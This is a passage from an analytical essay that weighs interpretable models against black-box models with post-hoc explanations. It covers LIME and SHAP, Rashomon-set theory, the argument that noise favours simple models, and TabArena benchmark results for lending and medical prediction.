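LIME relies on a smooth curve being nearly straight over a short range, and the analyst has to choose that range. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default for anyone who uses up to half of their credit limit, and adds one percentage point of risk for each percentage point of use above that. An applicant uses 40%. If the analyst fits LIME's line only to invented applicants who use between 30% and 50%, the line is flat, and credit use appears to have no effect. If the analyst gives equal weight to everyone between 0% and 80%, the best line rises by about 0.32 percentage points of risk per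 percentage point of use.

Both answers omit the fact that matters most to the applicant, that the risk starts to climb at 50%. Yet the narrower explanation matches the black box perfectly within its range, so it would pass the usual check on such methods, *local fidelity*.

Ribeiro and his co-authors claimed that LIME could faithfully explain the predictions of any classifier and so help people decide whether to trust it. In one example, a classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

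A year later, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee showed that LIME and several other methods explain a prediction by adding up one number per feature. They proved that within this family only Shapley values meet a short list of requirements, and they introduced SHAP, software for estimating them. They also reported that SHAP's scores agreed better with human intuition than those of earlier methods. Their proof leaves the choice of comparison group to the analyst, and that choice changed the main reason given for the loan refusal described earlier.

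Methods like these have practical advantages. A bank can use the same method on boosted trees and on a neural network, and keep using it after replacing the model. Its engineers can improve the model without having to keep it readable, while other people improve the explanations. A customer can also examine a supplier's model without seeing the code, if the supplier lets the customer submit invented cases. ProPublica had no such access to COMPAS and had to work from the scores of real defendants. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a narrower case, limited to open models that scientists use to make discoveries.

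Defenders usually concede that the explanations are approximations. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, compares them with the ideal gas law, which describes real gases inaccurately but still helps people understand them. But engineers know at which pressures and temperatures the gas law becomes unreliable, while someone reading a LIME explanation usually doesn't know when it is unreliable. Holm accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of well-tested scientific models.

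A more modest defence treats explanation methods as diagnostic instruments. Valerie Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, observe that an X-ray can show a fracture and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, though neither gives a doctor a general understanding of the patient's health. They ask researchers to name a specific use for each method, such as detecting one kind of false correlation, and then test whether it works for that use. They hold readable models to the same standard.

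### Trusting what has passed a trial

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London challenged the idea that doctors should not act on predictions they cannot explain, observing that they often prescribe treatments they cannot explain. They gave patients aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled account of why it works. According to *"Just" Accuracy?*, London holds that this gap in knowledge often makes no difference to how doctors practise or to what their patients are entitled to.

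London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, measured accuracy should come before explanation. Less accurate models put patients at risk, so London calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients in some other way.

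The comparison with drugs sets a high standard. A drug trial shows whether patients who take the drug do better than those who do not, while a test AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases whose outcomes are already on record. London recognises this difference and wants developers to compare a model with current practice in forward-looking trials that measure results patients care about. He also wants regulators to approve models only for named uses. The comparison of COMPAS with short rule lists used old records, so it falls far short of this standard.

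London also reinterprets the pneumonia study, in which asthma appeared to protect patients. The model's predictions were correct for patients who received the usual care, so a hospital could have used them to find people who did badly under that care and needed more. Using them to decide who could safely go home would have been a mistake, because the records could not show that. London is right about the records, but the researchers noticed the problem because a readable rule looked strange. A trial could also have exposed the danger, but only after the hospital had sent some asthmatic patients home.

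Another philosopher, Maya Krishnan, doubts that there is a single "black box problem". Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination. Krishnan thinks they should pursue that goal directly and consider every way of reaching it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, gives one of Krishnan's comparisons, in which tracing how an input passes through a neural network is like answering "why do you think so?" by describing which of your neurons fired. Such an answer may be true but does not justify what you think. Krishnan does not claim that the case for giving up the concept is decisive.

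The Florida records support this argument only in part. Researchers found the racial gap in COMPAS's mistakes by counting the mistakes, without looking inside the model. The short rule list had a similar gap, but its rules also let researchers suggest a cause.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) object to explanations of single predictions in medicine, a position that Holm sets out at length. A heat map that highlights part of a lung X-ray does not show what about that area affected the prediction. A doctor is likely to assume it was whatever they find suspicious there, so the explanation seems to confirm their opinion whether or not the model used the same evidence. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model. For decisions about individual patients, they want thorough validation on many different populations instead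 of explanations.

A later experiment compared seven heat-map methods with human experts on X-rays showing signs of ten conditions. The maps did worse, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. This result does not show whether the maps or the models were wrong, because a map that highlights the wrong area may accurately show what the model relied on. The problem is also milder for tabular data, where a score for "missed payments" at least refers to something definite.

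The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that hospitals often use explanations to restore confidence when a model is applied to patients unlike those in its training data, although the explanations are unstable and have had too little clinical testing.

*Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) shows how SHAP scores can make a good model look wrong. The researchers simulated hospital patients with suspected kidney disease, so that they knew every cause, and trained boosted trees on 20,000 of them. On 100,000 new patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80 and its predicted risks were accurate. SHAP ranked an insulin prescription as the most important feature and smoking as the least important. In the simulation, smoking causes kidney disease through high blood pressure, which was already one of the model's inputs. Insulin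 has no effect on the disease, but doctors prescribe it for diabetes, which does cause the disease and was not recorded in the data.

The scores also showed risk falling with age, although age raises the risk in the simulation. This happens because all the patients are in hospital. Older people are there for many reasons, while younger patients are more likely to be there because of kidney disease. The reversal helps the model predict correctly in that hospital, though a doctor might mistake it for a fault. Carriero and colleagues stress that a readable model would raise the same difficulty.

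The age effect looks just like the asthma effect, but it is harmless in its intended use, while the asthma effect could have killed people. To tell them apart, a doctor has to know how the data arose and what the hospital will do with the prediction.

### What a good test result can miss

When developers pick test cases at random from the original records, any quirk in the training data also appears in the test data, which is why the program that relied on message headers scored 94%. Advocates of testing reply that developers should test on data from other places. This would catch a model that depended on one hospital's X-ray machine, but it might not catch the asthma problem, since other hospitals probably also give extra care to asthmatic patients with pneumonia.

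Conditions also change after a model goes into use. The statistician David Cox, replying to Breiman, pointed out that people often need predictions for circumstances quite unlike those in their data, such as the effect on cancer rates of using fewer medical X-rays. Cox thought such predictions very uncertain without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about such cases. For ordinary drift, he proposed collecting new data and refitting the model, and London similarly asks for regular audits.

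Hoadley reported that his company rebuilt some of its main credit models every 18 to 24 months. A lender that counts defaults over two years, as in the FICO competition data, would not have complete results for its first borrowers until the model was due for replacement, so an audit based on those results would find faults late.

Hoadley tested his 27-feature scorecard on samples taken one, two and three years later, and it beat a more traditional card with fewer features every time. This is only one dataset, and both models were scorecards, but it counts against assuming that a model with fewer features will hold up better when conditions change.

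The hardest objection for advocates of testing is that test results don't explain a particular decision to the person who receives it. If a lender says that its model is right 90% of the time, a refused applicant still cannot tell whether their refusal is one of the mistakes. Holm gives a medical case from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which a validated system recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. The patient needs to weigh that against other treatments, but the doctor cannot say why the system ranked it first. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. As its full title indicates, *"Just" Accuracy?* extends the demand for explanations to the allocation of scarce medical resources, on grounds of fair procedure.

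London would probably answer that doctors' own judgements are often opaque, and that the reasons they give afterwards may not be what moved them. Krishnan's argument suggests asking why the applicant wants a reason. An applicant who suspects an error in the file could ask to see and correct it, and one who suspects discrimination could ask for error rates by group. *Justifiability and AI* proposes justifying algorithms instead of explaining them, because the cause of a decision may not be a good reason for it. A lender could truthfully explain that an applicant's postcode caused a refusal without showing that it should have counted. These answers deal with some complaints, but an applicant with a correct file and a fair lender still wouldn't know what to change before applying again. US law also requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, so an error rate would not be enough.

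### Questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between people who want readable models, people who explain black boxes and people who rely on testing depends on questions that evidence can answer, though no experiment can settle what a lender owes a refused applicant.

1. **How much accuracy do readable models give up on tabular data?** If the loss is negligible, neither Breiman's argument nor London's gives a reason to choose a black box. If it is large, Rudin's stricter rule would rarely apply, and using readable models anyway would cost money or lives.
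2. **What do importance scores measure when features overlap?** Breiman read them as information about the outcome, but a score that serves that purpose may mislead a refused applicant about the lender's model.
3. **Do equally accurate models rely on the same features?** Breiman's step from an accurate model to a fact about nature is much weaker if they do not. Hoadley argued that whenever a feature is important in one black box, someone could build an equally accurate one without it. Breiman admitted that "importance" still had no satisfactory theoretical definition.
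4. **Does a sparse model pick out the right features?** Breiman's logistic regression did not. If better methods also fail, people can see exactly how a readable model works and still learn the wrong lesson about the world.
5. **Do people make better decisions when they can see how a model works?** *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* maintains that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with a model more accurate. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations may make a model's wrong predictions harder to recognise.

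## Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin's theoretical argument that readable models should lose little accuracy starts from the observation that many quite different models often predict the same data about equally well. Breiman had used this observation against statisticians who trusted a single equation. There are 142,506 ways to choose five features out of 30, for instance, and it would be surprising if only one of them gave a good model. Breiman called the existence of many good models the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) borrows a definition of the effect that also requires there to be no evidence favouring one account over the others.

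Breiman saw the existence of many good models as a problem for anyone trying to learn about nature from a model. Rudin thinks it helps anyone who wants a readable model, because some of those good models may be simple.

### Counting the good models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the effect into two quantities. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f in a class F that satisfies

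L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ,

where L is the error on the training cases, "best" is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. The *Rashomon ratio* is the number of models in this set divided by the number in F. For models with continuous coefficients, volumes replace the counts.

Suppose a lender has checked 100 past borrowers for three warning signs. The lender considers every rule that lists none, some or all of the signs and predicts default for borrowers with at least one listed sign. There are eight such rules.

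| Signs on the list | Borrowers misclassified |
|---|---|
| None (predict no defaults) | 42 |
| Recent inquiry | 36 |
| High balance | 28 |
| High balance, recent inquiry | 28 |
| Missed payment, recent inquiry | 27 |
| All three | 26 |
| Missed payment | 25 |
| Missed payment, high balance | 23 |

With a margin of two percentage points, the Rashomon set has two members and the ratio is 2/8, or 0.25. One of the two uses missed payments alone, so the lender could drop the other signs if it accepted two extra mistakes per hundred borrowers. With a margin of five points, the set has six members and the ratio is 0.75.

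### From many good models to a simple one

Real classes are far too large to list like this, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr look for conditions under which a simple model must be in the set. They take a complicated class with a simple class inside it, such as linear models with any coefficients and scorecards with a few whole-number points. The distance between two models is a measure of how much their predictions differ. The main result assumes three things:

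1. Every good complicated model has a simple model within some distance δ of it.
2. Error changes smoothly, so that two models a distance δ apart differ in error by at most K × δ, for some fixed number K.
3. The Rashomon set of the complicated class is large enough to contain a whole ball of models, meaning everything within δ of some central model.

The model at the centre of the ball is good, so there is a simple model within δ of it. That simple model is also good, because every model in the ball is. If four separate balls fit in the set, it contains at least four simple models. If we also assume that errors have an upper limit and that the training cases are a random sample, the simple models should do about as well on new cases.

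The first two assumptions already imply much of this conclusion. If K is 1 and some simple model lies within 0.02 of the best complicated one, its error is at most two percentage points higher, regardless of how many other good models there are. A large Rashomon set helps when simple models are more thinly spread, because it is more likely to include one. The smoothness assumption can fail when error is a count of mistakes, since moving a predicted risk from 49% to 51% may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

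They also consider the case where the simple models are drawn at random from the complicated ones. If 1% of the complicated models were good, a draw of 459 would have a 99% chance of including a good one (1 − 0.99^459). They call this example artificial. They estimated the proportion of good models on 38 public datasets, using decision trees of depth seven and a five-point margin, and even the proportions they classed as large were around 10^−37 per cent. At that proportion, a random draw would need more than 10^39 simple models to have the same chance of success. The proportion is tiny because nearly all possible trees predict poorly, so the case for simple models has to rest on their being close to good complicated ones.

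The same experiments gave some indirect support. When the ratio was relatively large, five standard methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, performed within about five points of each other. But they sometimes performed similarly when the ratio was small too, so a small ratio is not evidence that simple models will fail.

### How noise leads to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the large number of good models for real datasets to *noise*, meaning variation in the outcome that the features do not determine. For example, two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one of them loses a job. The paper describes four steps from noise to simpler models.

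First, noise makes each model's error more variable from case to case. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, a model that is wrong on 10% of cases has an error variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Suppose noise flips 20% of the recorded outcomes at random. A fifth of the 10% that the model had wrong become right, leaving 8%, and a fifth of the 90% it had right become wrong, adding 18%. The error rate rises to 26%, and the variance to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19.

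Second, the extra variance makes training error a worse guide to test error. On 400 cases, the typical sampling error in this model's measured error rises from 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points. A program that searches thousands of models for the lowest training error will partly select models that did well by luck, and more so when the data are noisier.

Third, the analyst notices the gap between training and test error and switches to a simpler class of models. To simulate this, Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets and used cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on cases held out from training, to choose the depth of a decision tree. The more noise they added, the shallower the best tree became.

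Fourth, good models make up a larger share of the simpler class. Allowing trees one more level adds many more bad trees than good ones, so the Rashomon ratio falls as the class grows. Because the simpler class has so many good models, the analyst may then find an even simpler one, by the earlier argument about balls.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. On 19 datasets, the ratio fell when the researchers let trees grow from one level to seven, or let linear models use up to four features instead of one. They proved the fourth step only for complete trees on yes-or-no features, assuming that every end point of a good tree classifies a clear majority of its cases correctly and that some features are useless on their own. They also proved a direct link between noise and the ratio for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, but that proof covers noise in the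 features, not in the outcomes. They acknowledge that the general connection between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

In the fourth step, "good" means close to the best model in the *simpler* class, so a high ratio does not show that any of these models matches the best complicated one. Evidence of such a match has to come from the third step, in which the analyst checks that simplifying did not make test results worse.

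Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set even when the analyst doesn't simplify anything. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets and found that the number of good trees of depth four rose, on average, with the noise.

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculate how much simpler the best model should become when noise is added to the outcomes. If a share ρ of outcomes flips at random, a penalty of λ for each rule has the same effect, on average, as a penalty of λ/(1 − 2ρ) on the original data. In the Florida study of rearrest, each extra rule had to correct about 31 people to be worth including. With a fifth of the outcomes flipped, it would have to correct about 52 (31 ÷ 0.6), so fewer rules would qualify. In slides on this work, Boner and colleagues list eight lending and criminal-justice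 datasets on which they claim trees with four to ten end points match black boxes. Broader benchmarks can test this claim.

### Noisy and noise-free problems

In the 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin uses this theory to explain why complicated models transformed some fields and not others. Detecting a chair in a picture is a noise-free problem because the answer for a given picture is fixed, while predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend is noisy because people with the same record behave differently. Neural networks now dominate work on images and language, but Rudin writes that they "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, and that the theory explains why they can't. For such problems, Rudin advises researchers to stop chasing tiny gains in accuracy and look for models that people can use more easily.

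Breiman's consulting included both sorts of problem. One project tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather measurements, and failed because it produced too many false alarms. Another tried to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether the compound contained chlorine. The compound's structure determines the answer, so this is much closer to the chair problem. A decision tree was right 95% of the time, so a tree can evidently succeed even when there is no noise.

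Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give another exception in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. The labels in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, have very little noise, yet almost any method can read the digits because they look so different from each other. Rudin and colleagues also concede that if a complicated formula determines the outcome exactly, the Rashomon set can be extremely small.

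A black box's predictions are the exact output of a complicated formula, so a simple surrogate trained to imitate them will usually lose accuracy. A simple model trained on the real outcomes may still predict those outcomes as accurately as the black box does, so a surrogate's poor fit is not evidence that the problem needs a black box.

Rudin and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that knowing only that noise is present is enough to determine whether simple and accurate models will exist, because the amount of data also matters. With a million cases instead of 400, the sampling error in the worked example falls from 2.2 percentage points to 0.04, and the analyst has much less reason to simplify.

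Whether an accurate simple model exists also depends on the shape of the true pattern. In a ten-gene version of the earlier two-gene illness, each gene is independently present in half the population, and the illness affects people who carry an odd number of them. A laboratory records 20% of outcomes wrongly at random. With a million patients, a tree with 1,024 end points would have nearly 1,000 patients at each, enough to learn the pattern and reach the lowest possible error of 20%. A tree that uses at most nine genes per patient would be wrong half the time. The first assumption about balls therefore fails even though the data are very noisy, because no shallow tree comes close to the deep one's accuracy.

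Rudin's essay does state the condition that simple models must be able to approximate the complicated ones well. Real tabular data probably rarely look like the ten-gene illness, but that is an empirical claim that the theory cannot establish.

### Finding the model and reading it

Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be difficult. Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. According to Rudin and colleagues, the older greedy program CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many attempts on different samples of the data. Newer programs have made the search easier. On the FICO loan data, a modern solver took about eight seconds to find a tree with seven end points that roughly matched the black boxes. Another program, TreeFARMS, lists every good sparse tree for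 many datasets of ordinary size, so an expert can reject a tree that looks wrong and choose another.

A simpler model may still be unreadable. In the proofs, "simpler" only means that a model belongs to a smaller class. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to data for boosted trees, the best number of trees fell, but a model of 100 trees is not much easier to read than one of 200. Rudin's standard is stricter. She wants a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and the theorems do not guarantee one. An analyst can also miss a readable model by searching the wrong class. In the ten-gene illness example, the rule "Predict illness if the number of genes is odd" would fit on an index card, but an analyst who searched only for short trees would conclude that no simple model worked.

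The number of good models also depends on how the analyst defines "good". *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that some researchers define the set of good models by training error and others by performance on unseen data. This choice can determine whether a simple model qualifies. If the set is defined by training error, a very deep tree that makes no mistakes on its training cases could exclude every short tree, even if the short ones predicted new cases better.

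The margin is also a choice. A margin of five percentage points allows 5,000 more mistakes on 100,000 loan applications than the best model makes. In an idealised calculation, *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows that as the number of records grows, nearly all the models in a Rashomon set have errors close to the highest the margin allows. A lender who picks a model from the set because it is short, without comparing its error with the best model's, could easily lose most of those five points of accuracy.

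## How much accuracy simpler models give up in practice

The theory gives reasons to expect that a good simple model exists, but only tests on real data can show how much accuracy it gives up. The results depend on how simple the model has to be, and on whether researchers count how often it is less accurate than a black-box model or measure the size of the difference.

### Studies that found little or no loss

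Much of the early evidence came from medicine. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 71 studies comparing logistic regression with methods such as random forests and neural networks. In the 145 comparisons the reviewers judged at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning had an advantage about equivalent to raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.81.

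This pattern fits Rudin's complaint about careless comparisons, since machine learning's advantage appeared only where the testing was suspect. But the average difference of zero had a wide margin of error. Around an AUC of 0.75, the true difference could be up to about 0.03 in either direction, which is larger than many of the gaps in newer benchmarks. The typical study also had only about 1,250 patients, too few for a flexible method to learn much that a simple one would miss. The review is now mainly of historical interest because the strongest methods of 2026 did not exist when it appeared.

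Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested newer readable models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other common models on 20 tabular datasets, tuning each model, which took 68,500 model runs in total. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This refutes the belief that readable models are always less accurate, but they could still lose to the others more often than they beat them.

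*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, but it can't show how much accuracy interpretable models give up because it doesn't include any black boxes, such as boosted trees or neural networks. It tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. Methods that handle both kinds of outcome are counted twice, so there are 12 different methods.

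Billa and colleagues compared readable models and found that EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, clearly beat ordinary linear models on numerical outcomes. On yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. Methods that explicitly search for sparse models took much longer to train.

### Ratings on 51 datasets

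The best evidence that simpler models give up real accuracy comes from *TabArena*, a public benchmark by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tables made from images or sound. They tested most models with default settings and with 200 random alternatives. A model's strongest entry is usually an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several well-performing versions.

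The benchmark is fair to EBMs. EBM developers supplied the range of settings to try, and a few EBM runs were allowed to exceed the one-hour time limit. The organisers disclose that several of them built competing models and that one is affiliated with a company that sells such models.

Anyone can submit a model to TabArena. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from October 2026, which had 99 entries. The table shows five of them. LightGBM is a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, and Kumo Tabular is a *tabular foundation model*, a large neural network already trained on many other tables. Every entry except Kumo Tabular is tuned and ensembled.

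| Model | Elo rating | EBM's expected win rate against it | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular | 1,957 | 2% | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 29% | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 61% | 22.7% |
| Linear models | 988 | 82% | 33.8% |

Elo ratings come from chess. Each dataset serves as a contest between every pair of models, and the ratings summarise who beat whom. A model rated D points below another should win a share of contests equal to

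1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

The EBM is rated 156 points below LightGBM, so it should win 1/(1 + 10^0.39), or 29%, of their contests. On 51 datasets that means about 15 wins against LightGBM, and perhaps one against Kumo Tabular. These wins are estimated from the ratings rather than counted, and each rating depends on all the other entries. The same calculation on the 2025 leaderboard gives the EBM only 20% against LightGBM.

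By this measure, the readable EBM is clearly less accurate than LightGBM, although it beats the random forest, the black box that Breiman recommended in 2001. Much of LightGBM's lead comes from tuning and ensembling. With default settings, the EBM rates 1,191 and LightGBM 1,184.

An Elo rating counts a win by a hair the same as a rout. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report *improvability*, which measures the size of a model's losses. For each dataset it is

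(the model's error − the best model's error) / (the model's error),

and the leaderboard shows the average over all datasets. When the outcome is yes or no, the error is 1 minus the AUC. An EBM with an AUC of 0.80 has an error of 0.20. If the best model has an AUC of 0.84, its error is 0.16, and the EBM's improvability is 20%.

Converted roughly to error, these percentages mean that if the best model on a typical dataset has an error of 100, Kumo Tabular's is about 105, LightGBM's 121, the EBM's 126 and a linear model's 151. Moving from the EBM to LightGBM removes about 4% of the error, and moving from the EBM to Kumo Tabular removes about 17%. Moving from a linear model to the EBM also removes about 17%, but replacing straight lines with curves sacrifices some readability. These comparisons slightly overstate how far each model falls short, because the best of 99 entries on any one dataset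 has often benefited from luck.

The loss in accuracy also depends on whether the outcome is a category or a number. The EBM should beat LightGBM 34% of the time on the 38 datasets with a categorical outcome, but only 11% of the time on the 13 with a numerical one. Several of those 13 come from physics and engineering, where the features nearly determine the outcome through a complicated formula. In the 2025 results, EBMs predicted the noise from an aircraft wing section with a typical error of 1.9 decibels, against 1.5 for LightGBM and 1.1 for an early foundation model. For medical insurance charges, which depend far more on chance, EBMs did very slightly better than LightGBM, with a typical error of $4,499 against $4,512.

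Even an EBM is not always readable. One TabArena dataset, on how molecules affect a biological target, has nearly 1,800 features, which gives an EBM too many curves for a person to study. An EBM with few enough curves to read might be less accurate. TabArena also includes no scorecards, rule lists or optimal sparse trees, so its results don't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a model small enough to fit on an index card.

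### What the gaps mean for loans and patients

Averages over 51 datasets combine subjects as different as wing sections and borrowers, so the next table gives AUCs for individual problems in lending and medicine. These come from the 2025 results and use tuned and ensembled versions of the first three models. The last column shows the highest AUC that any single type of model reached.

| Prediction | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best |
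|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, FICO home-equity loans | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default, credit cards | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Serious arrears, "Give Me Some Credit" | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Bad credit risk, German loans | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Onset of diabetes | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 0.672 |

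The EBM's AUC is never more than 0.009 below the best model's. The largest gap is on the German loans, where there are only 1,000 borrowers and a single model's AUC varies by about 0.02 from one test split to another. The linear models trail by more, especially on the credit card data. On the FICO data, where Rudin reported that black boxes had no advantage, an EBM trails the best model by 0.002.

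How such differences affect decisions depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose the scores of future defaulters and of good payers follow bell curves of equal width, and a card company sets its cut-off so that it wrongly refuses 20% of good payers. Of every 1,000 applicants who would have defaulted, the linear model would catch about 536, the EBM about 606 and the best model about 614.

Eight extra defaulters per thousand matter more to a large lender than to a small one. A company that receives 10,000 such applications a year would avoid roughly 80 more defaults, saving $400,000 if each costs $5,000. That could easily cover a data scientist's salary. A small lender with 50 would-be defaulters a year would not notice the difference. In both cases, nearly all the benefit comes from replacing the linear model with the EBM.

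One medical dataset, which sorts 1,014 pregnant women into three levels of risk, appears to be an exception. The gap between models there is large for a medical decision. Erickson and colleagues report the log loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what actually happened. Converting the losses back into probabilities shows that the EBM typically gave the correct level a probability of about 57%, compared with 63% for LightGBM and 67% for the best foundation model.

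There is reason to doubt this result, though. Nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the outcomes of the most similar training cases, also beat the EBM on these data, even though it ranks last on the benchmark overall. Perhaps many test patients are nearly identical to patients in the training set, so a model can do well by memorising cases. On a dataset about complications after heart attacks, the EBM was again close to the best model, at 64% against 65%.

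TabArena has no criminal-justice data, and its organisers excluded datasets that raised ethical concerns. The best available comparison is still the Florida study of rule lists and COMPAS.

All these AUCs date from 2025, before Kumo Tabular and its closest rivals, so newer models may have widened the gaps. But when linear models, boosted trees and neural networks all score within 0.015 of each other, as they do on the FICO data, most of the remaining error is probably due to chance.

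### Do foundation models refute the argument from noise?

Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks, now lead the tabular leaderboards. This seems to contradict Rudin's claim that neural networks can't help much with many noisy problems.

*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained entirely on artificial tables. To make each table, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, picks random functions to connect them, and records some of the variables as columns. It then adds imperfections such as noisy measurements, missing values and blocks of correlated features. The network is given some rows with their outcomes and must predict the outcomes of the rest. The largest version was trained on about 138 million such tables.

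After training, the network's 214 million weights stay fixed. A lender gives the network a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, along with a new applicant's details, and the network produces a prediction in a single pass, without the usual step of fitting a model to the lender's data. This makes the network even harder to interpret than boosted trees, because each prediction depends on both the fixed weights and the lender's records.

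Kumo Tabular came first on eight benchmarks, although it was nearly tied with another foundation model, LimiX-2, on TabArena. These results refute the claim that complicated models can't beat simple ones on noisy data, if "can't" means "never". Even older foundation models from 2025 did slightly better than simple ones on some noisy problems. One predicted which customers would leave a bank with an AUC of 0.874, against 0.864 for the EBM.

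The theory is also incomplete here, because it includes only one way to avoid fitting chance patterns, which is to use a simpler model. A foundation model trained on millions of noisy tables has learned which patterns tend to hold up on new rows, so it can reduce overfitting on a small, noisy dataset without being simple.

But a model can win often by small margins. In the artificial example with X1, X2 and X3, noise limits every model to explaining about 52% of the variance. A model that explained 51.9% would beat one that explained 51.5% in nearly every large test, but no user would notice the difference. The gaps between foundation models are often small too. On a benchmark of 101 numerical outcomes, Kumo Tabular beat LimiX-2 on 68, yet their error scores were within 1% of each other on 59. Most of the gains over an EBM in the lending and medical table above are also tiny, as Rudin would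 expect.

One of TabArena's largest gaps is on data that Rudin helped to collect for a paper on readable rule sets. The task is to predict whether a driver will accept a coupon, which is surely noisy because it depends on taste. The EBM had an AUC of 0.807, LightGBM 0.845 and a neural network 0.852. Under the same assumptions as for the card company, the neural network would identify about 88 more of every 1,000 willing drivers. This may be a less clear counterexample than it looks, because each person in the survey answered questions about many situations. When researchers split the rows at random, the same person can appear in both training and test data, and a flexible model may gain by recognising individuals, which wouldn't help a shop that sends coupons to strangers.

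TabArena uses only random splits, but a lender must predict next year's defaults from last year's, and a hospital may buy a model trained elsewhere. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes splits by date and by group, as well as some very large tables. Prior Labs, which develops foundation models, acknowledges in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that ordinary tuned neural networks still did best on those harder cases, though the gap had narrowed. Qu and colleagues also got their lowest rankings on grouped data and on tables with over 100,000 rows.

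The leaderboards that Cheng and colleagues reproduce suggest that simpler models lose less often on BeyondArena than on TabArena. Linear models would be expected to beat LightGBM in about 20% of contests on BeyondArena, compared with 8% on TabArena, and LightGBM would be expected to beat Kumo Tabular in 17%, compared with 4%. The way the benchmarks split their data may not be the reason, because they also differ in many other ways. BeyondArena's table has no EBM, so the most useful comparison is missing.

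Foundation models may be especially weak on very noisy problems. The program that makes Kumo Tabular's artificial tables discards any whose outcome a small group of decision trees can't predict better than a simple average. Cheng and colleagues, whose own model relies on a similar filter, warn that it may remove the weak, noisy signal that many real datasets contain, but they have not measured how much this matters.

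### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Supporters of readable models have a more basic objection to all these rankings, which is that benchmarks do not let people improve their data. The manhole project showed that people can do this in practice. Erickson and colleagues agree that creating better features could raise accuracy and change the order of the models.

The chance to find data errors is a good reason to build a readable model early in a project, but a weaker reason to deploy it. Once analysts have used an EBM to find the errors and have corrected them, they could give the corrected table to Kumo Tabular and may well get better predictions than the EBM's.

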